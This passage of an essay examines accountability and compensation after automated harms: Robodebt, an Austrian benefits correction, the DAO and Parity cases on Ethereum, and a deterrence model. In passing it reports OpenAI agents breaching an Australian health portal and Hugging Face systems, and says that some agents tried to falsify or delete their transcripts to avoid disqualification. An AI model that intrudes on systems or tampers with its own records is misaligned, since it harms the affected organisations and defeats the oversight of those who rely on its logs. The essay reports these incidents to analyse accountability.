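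OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company should have informed those affected much sooner, even with partial information. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach might never have become known without the email. That makes the delay more serious, because the agency had no reason to fix the flaw until the email arrived, and someone with worse intentions could have exploited it in the meantime.

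A better procedure would include two notices. The first, sent to a named contact within a day or two, would describe what seems to have happened and what is still unknown. The second would follow when the facts are clear. In the household's case, the agency could write as soon as it found duplicates in the import: "We may have counted your income twice. We have restarted your payments while we check." If the suspicion turned out to be wrong, restarting the payments would cost a month's benefit, which is small compared with an eviction.

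Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its review "found no evidence of patient records being accessed". That alone would be weak reassurance, since an incomplete log can also contain no evidence of access. ITPro reports that the portal does not hold data about individuals, which is a better reason for reassurance.

Finding everyone affected can be a large task. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents with its agents, and said publicly that it was spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for others. However, a benefits agency with a well-structured log can find duplicated pay records with a single query.

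### Compensating for harm: Robodebt

Services Australia also runs Centrelink, which pays Australia's welfare benefits. From 2015 to 2019, Centrelink used a much more damaging automated system, which became known as Robodebt, to look for people who had been overpaid. The system divided a person's annual income, as recorded by the tax office, evenly across the year's 26 fortnights and compared the average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight.

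This method fails for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, lost her job, and correctly reported no income while she received benefits in the second half. Her annual income of A$26,000 averaged A$1,000 a fortnight. The system counted A$1,000 of income in every fortnight for which she had reported none, and calculated a debt. She had to prove the debt was wrong, sometimes with payslips that were several years old.

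A proof of this calculation would have been valid, since 26,000 divided by 26 is 1,000. A validator could have found the error if someone had coded the legal rule, under which the benefit depended on the income in each fortnight. The correct verdict would have been "undecidable", because the annual figure does not show the income in each fortnight.

In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated in this way was unlawful. In its 2021 judgment on the first settlement, the court said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them had paid a total of roughly A$751 million.

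| Measure | Amount | People |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment, agreed in 2020 | More than A$720 million | About 400,000 in the settlement as a whole |
| Demands dropped, agreed in 2020 | A$400 million | Included above |
| First compensation, agreed in 2020 | A$112 million | Included above |
| Second compensation, approved in June 2026 | A$475 million | About 125,000 |

The 2020 figures come from TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*, and the 2026 figures come from SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*. Compensation averaged about A$280 a person in the first settlement and about A$3,800 in the second. The second settlement totals A$548.5 million, including legal and administrative costs. Overall, Robodebt has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion.

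New evidence led to the second settlement. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that government lawyers had doubted the legality of averaging before the scheme began. The claimants then reopened their case. Complete logs of every calculation would not have revealed these doubts, because the evidence was in legal advice and emails between officials. An organisation that preserves evidence after a harmful decision therefore has to keep the papers that explain why it adopted the system.

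Compensation is also slow, with payments due before the end of 2026, at least seven years after the debts. *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* (AAP News) reports that the government planned a law to exempt the payments from tax and income tests, so that compensation for a false debt would not reduce anyone's current benefit. *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reports a further dispute in August over how much of the payout should go to the company that had financed the lawsuit.

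Compensation could not repair some of the harm Robodebt caused. The Royal Commission, which called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", found that it had made many people feel like criminals and pushed vulnerable people further into debt. It also linked the scheme to at least three known suicides. Compensation for a death can go to the family but not to the person who received the false debt. Felicity Button, one of the lead claimants, described the settlement as bittersweet because some people had suffered irreparable damage.

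When an agency has paid people too little, it can use good records to repay them without a lawsuit. Austria's public employment service miscalculated benefits because of a legal error about 25 years old. Krone's *AMS Retroactive Payments* reports that the service will recalculate each case and pay about €135 million by the end of January 2027, an average of €400 per person, without anyone having to apply. The law limits these payments to the three years before 22 September 2026, so someone whose benefits ended in 2020 gets nothing, even if the records document the loss.

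### Responsibility and repair

Australia documented Robodebt more thoroughly than most governments document their failures, but few officials faced consequences. The Royal Commission's 990-page report referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which declined in June 2024 to investigate them. *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals*, in The Canberra Times, reported that the NACC considered the facts already fully explored and pointed out that it could neither sanction anyone nor offer victims redress.

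After an independent review, the commission reversed its decision. It heard 39 witnesses in private and published a 445-page report, according to Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*, an opinion piece that criticises the secrecy. The commission found two of the six corrupt, but no prosecution followed, according to another opinion piece, On Line Opinion's *Australia’s anti-corruption commissions have gone too far*. Separately, the Public Service Commissioner found that several current and former officials had breached their obligations. The available sanctions, which ranged from a reprimand to demotion, have little effect on officials who have already left.

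Records can show who signed an order, but not whether that person had a duty to question it or whether someone higher up had made questioning it pointless. In the household's case, the log would show which official approved the faulty import, but whoever decided to run it without a check for duplicates may have made the more serious mistake. An agency can make responsibility easier to determine by naming, before the system starts, who is responsible for each part of it.

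Correcting the system is the step organisations most easily leave unfinished, because public attention has moved on by then. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* reports that a national audit found Services Australia had not fully carried out the Royal Commission's recommendations on data matching. The agency had published only 13 of 32 protocols describing how it matches people's data. Between July 2019 and June 2025, it processed only 27% of confirmed data breaches within the required time.

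A repair also depends on finding the right cause. In the household's case the cause is simple, and the agency can test a corrected import on the old records. An AI agent's transcript shows what it did but may not show why training produced that behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies address the cause, which could take months. METR's own investigation of the Hugging Face breach did neither. OpenAI has announced tighter network limits and closer monitoring of its agents' reasoning, but outsiders cannot yet judge whether these are enough.

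### When a community can overrule the result

In some systems, a group of people can reverse an effect that no single person can. Two cases on Ethereum, a public blockchain, show how much reversal depends on whether the group agrees. Anyone can read every transfer on Ethereum, so the evidence was complete in both cases.

The DAO was an investment fund run by a smart contract. It had raised around 12 million ether, Ethereum's currency, when an attacker exploited a flaw in June 2016 and diverted about 3.6 million. The contract's rules prevented the attacker from withdrawing this ether for several weeks. In that time, developers wrote a new version of Ethereum's software that moved The DAO's ether, including the diverted part, to a contract from which investors could reclaim their money. On 20 July, most of the people who ran the network's computers switched to the new version.

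The record of the theft is still there. The new software only overrode the theft's result from a certain point on, though people often say it rewrote Ethereum's history. A minority rejected the change and kept running the old version, now called Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the ether.

In November 2017 a user, apparently by accident, deleted shared code on which hundreds of wallets made by the company Parity depended. The owners could still see their balances but could no longer move the funds. In April 2018 a developer proposed a software change that would restore the code. In a vote weighted by how much ether people held, about 55% opposed the change, and the network never adopted it.

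| | The DAO, 2016 | Parity wallets, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Ether affected | About 3.6 million | About 514,000 |
| Value at the time | Roughly $50 million to $60 million | Roughly $150 million |
| Public record | Complete | Complete |
| Could new software restore the ether? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the network adopt it? | Yes, but a minority split off | No |

The records were useful in both cases because they showed exactly which accounts a repair had to change, but they did not determine whether the repair would happen. The DAO had held about a seventh of all ether, so many of the people deciding had a stake in the outcome, and the attacker's waiting period set a deadline. The Parity failure affected far fewer people, and opponents feared both another split and a habit of rescuing people who had used faulty software. More than half of the frozen ether belonged to a foundation with close ties to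 Parity's founder, which made the rescue look like a favour.

These would be bad reasons for a benefits agency, though they may have been sound for a currency whose users value its resistance to interference. A household's claim should not depend on how many influential people have suffered the same loss. The power to correct a decision therefore has to exist in law beforehand, with a named body that must use it when the conditions are met.

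### Do provable records deter harm?

Supporters of provable records can argue that the main benefit of these records is preventing harm. An organisation that knows it cannot later deny what its software did has a reason to be careful. Research on crime supports part of this argument, since the likelihood of being caught generally deters people more than the severity of the punishment does.

A simple model makes the argument precise. A party that weighs only money will avoid a harmful shortcut if

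*p* · *L* > *g*

where *p* is the probability that it has to pay, *L* is the amount, and *g* is what it gains from the shortcut. Suppose a contractor can save 100,000 by leaving out the check for duplicates and would owe 400,000 for the resulting harm. If victims can prove their case only one time in five, the contractor expects to pay 80,000, so the shortcut is worthwhile. If tamper-evident logs and proofs raise *p* to 90%, the expected payment is 360,000, and the check is the cheaper choice.

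But if the contractor has only 50,000, it can't lose more than that, so the shortcut stays profitable even when *p* is 100%. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this "judgment proof problem" in 1986. A deposit or compulsory insurance can solve it, but only if someone requires one of them before the software runs.

Compensation through the courts also requires a defendant who can be identified and can pay. The DAO attacker's transactions are on a complete public record, but the address has no name attached, and no court has held anyone liable. The person who froze the Parity wallets was known only by a pseudonym, and few individuals could have paid $150 million in compensation.

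Even a party that can pay compensation may not care whether it has to. Taxpayers paid the compensation for Robodebt, not the officials and ministers who ran the scheme. In the model, *L* is then close to zero for the people who make the decision, so better evidence changes little. Personal consequences such as dismissal could change that, but the aftermath of Robodebt shows that they do not automatically follow a thorough report.

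Software agents own nothing and cannot pay compensation, so liability can only work on the people who build and run them. The Hugging Face agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, so many looked for ways to falsify or delete the transcripts. An operator should therefore not expect an agent to behave just because its actions are logged.

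Companies like OpenAI fit the argument better because they have a name, assets and a reputation to lose. Australia has set up a task force to consider, among other things, whether the Medicare breach was a crime. Hugging Face reported its intrusion to the police before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, but The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that the case still raises questions about liability and disclosure.

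But the threat of liability can also make companies less willing to look for harm or report it. Australia learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI searched its own records and sent an email. METR writes that it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators, and that this influenced the drafting. A law can reduce this problem by punishing late reports and missing records more heavily than prompt admissions. The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome such a rule.

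Finally, proving the facts does not guarantee liability, because a claimant usually still has to show that someone broke a duty and that this caused the loss. Records can also implicate the wrong person, as Horizon's did. The case for deterrence is thus strongest where a solvent, identifiable organisation makes decisions about other people, must keep its records beyond its own control, and pays for mistakes from a budget its managers care about. A public benefits agency is such an organisation, but it often doesn't pay for mistakes from a budget its managers care about.

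### What the household gets back

The benefits agency stops the faulty import, copies the relevant logs and searches them for pay records with the same reference number. If it issued 10,000 orders to stop benefits in each of the four months and 2% were wrong for this reason, the search finds 800 households. The agency writes to all of them, but a household that has lost its home may never see a letter sent to its old address. It would be safer to pay the arrears at once into the account that used to receive the benefit, with a short message in the payment reference, and to ask welfare organisations to help find households that do not respond.

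The household receives the 1,200 the agency withheld, but this doesn't cover what it had to spend because the money was missing. Suppose it paid 100 in late fees and 900 for the move, and its new flat costs 150 more a month. After a year, these extra costs come to 2,800, more than twice the back payment. The agency's log contains none of them, so the household has to prove them with its own receipts, the landlord's letters and its bank statements. Whether the agency must pay depends on the country's law. An agency can do better by offering a fixed sum for typical costs without asking for receipts, as long as people with larger losses can still claim the rest.

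The agency can also use its records to limit further damage. An eviction may lead other landlords to turn the household down. The agency could give the household a signed letter to show them, stating that the agency stopped the benefit by mistake and listing the dates and amounts. It could also send the same correction to credit bureaus and the housing office.

Such a letter may help the household rent another flat. Its children may still have to change schools, and its old neighbours are in another part of town. It has also spent four months trying to convince an office that it earned 1,600, not 2,600, and it may hesitate to apply the next time it needs help.
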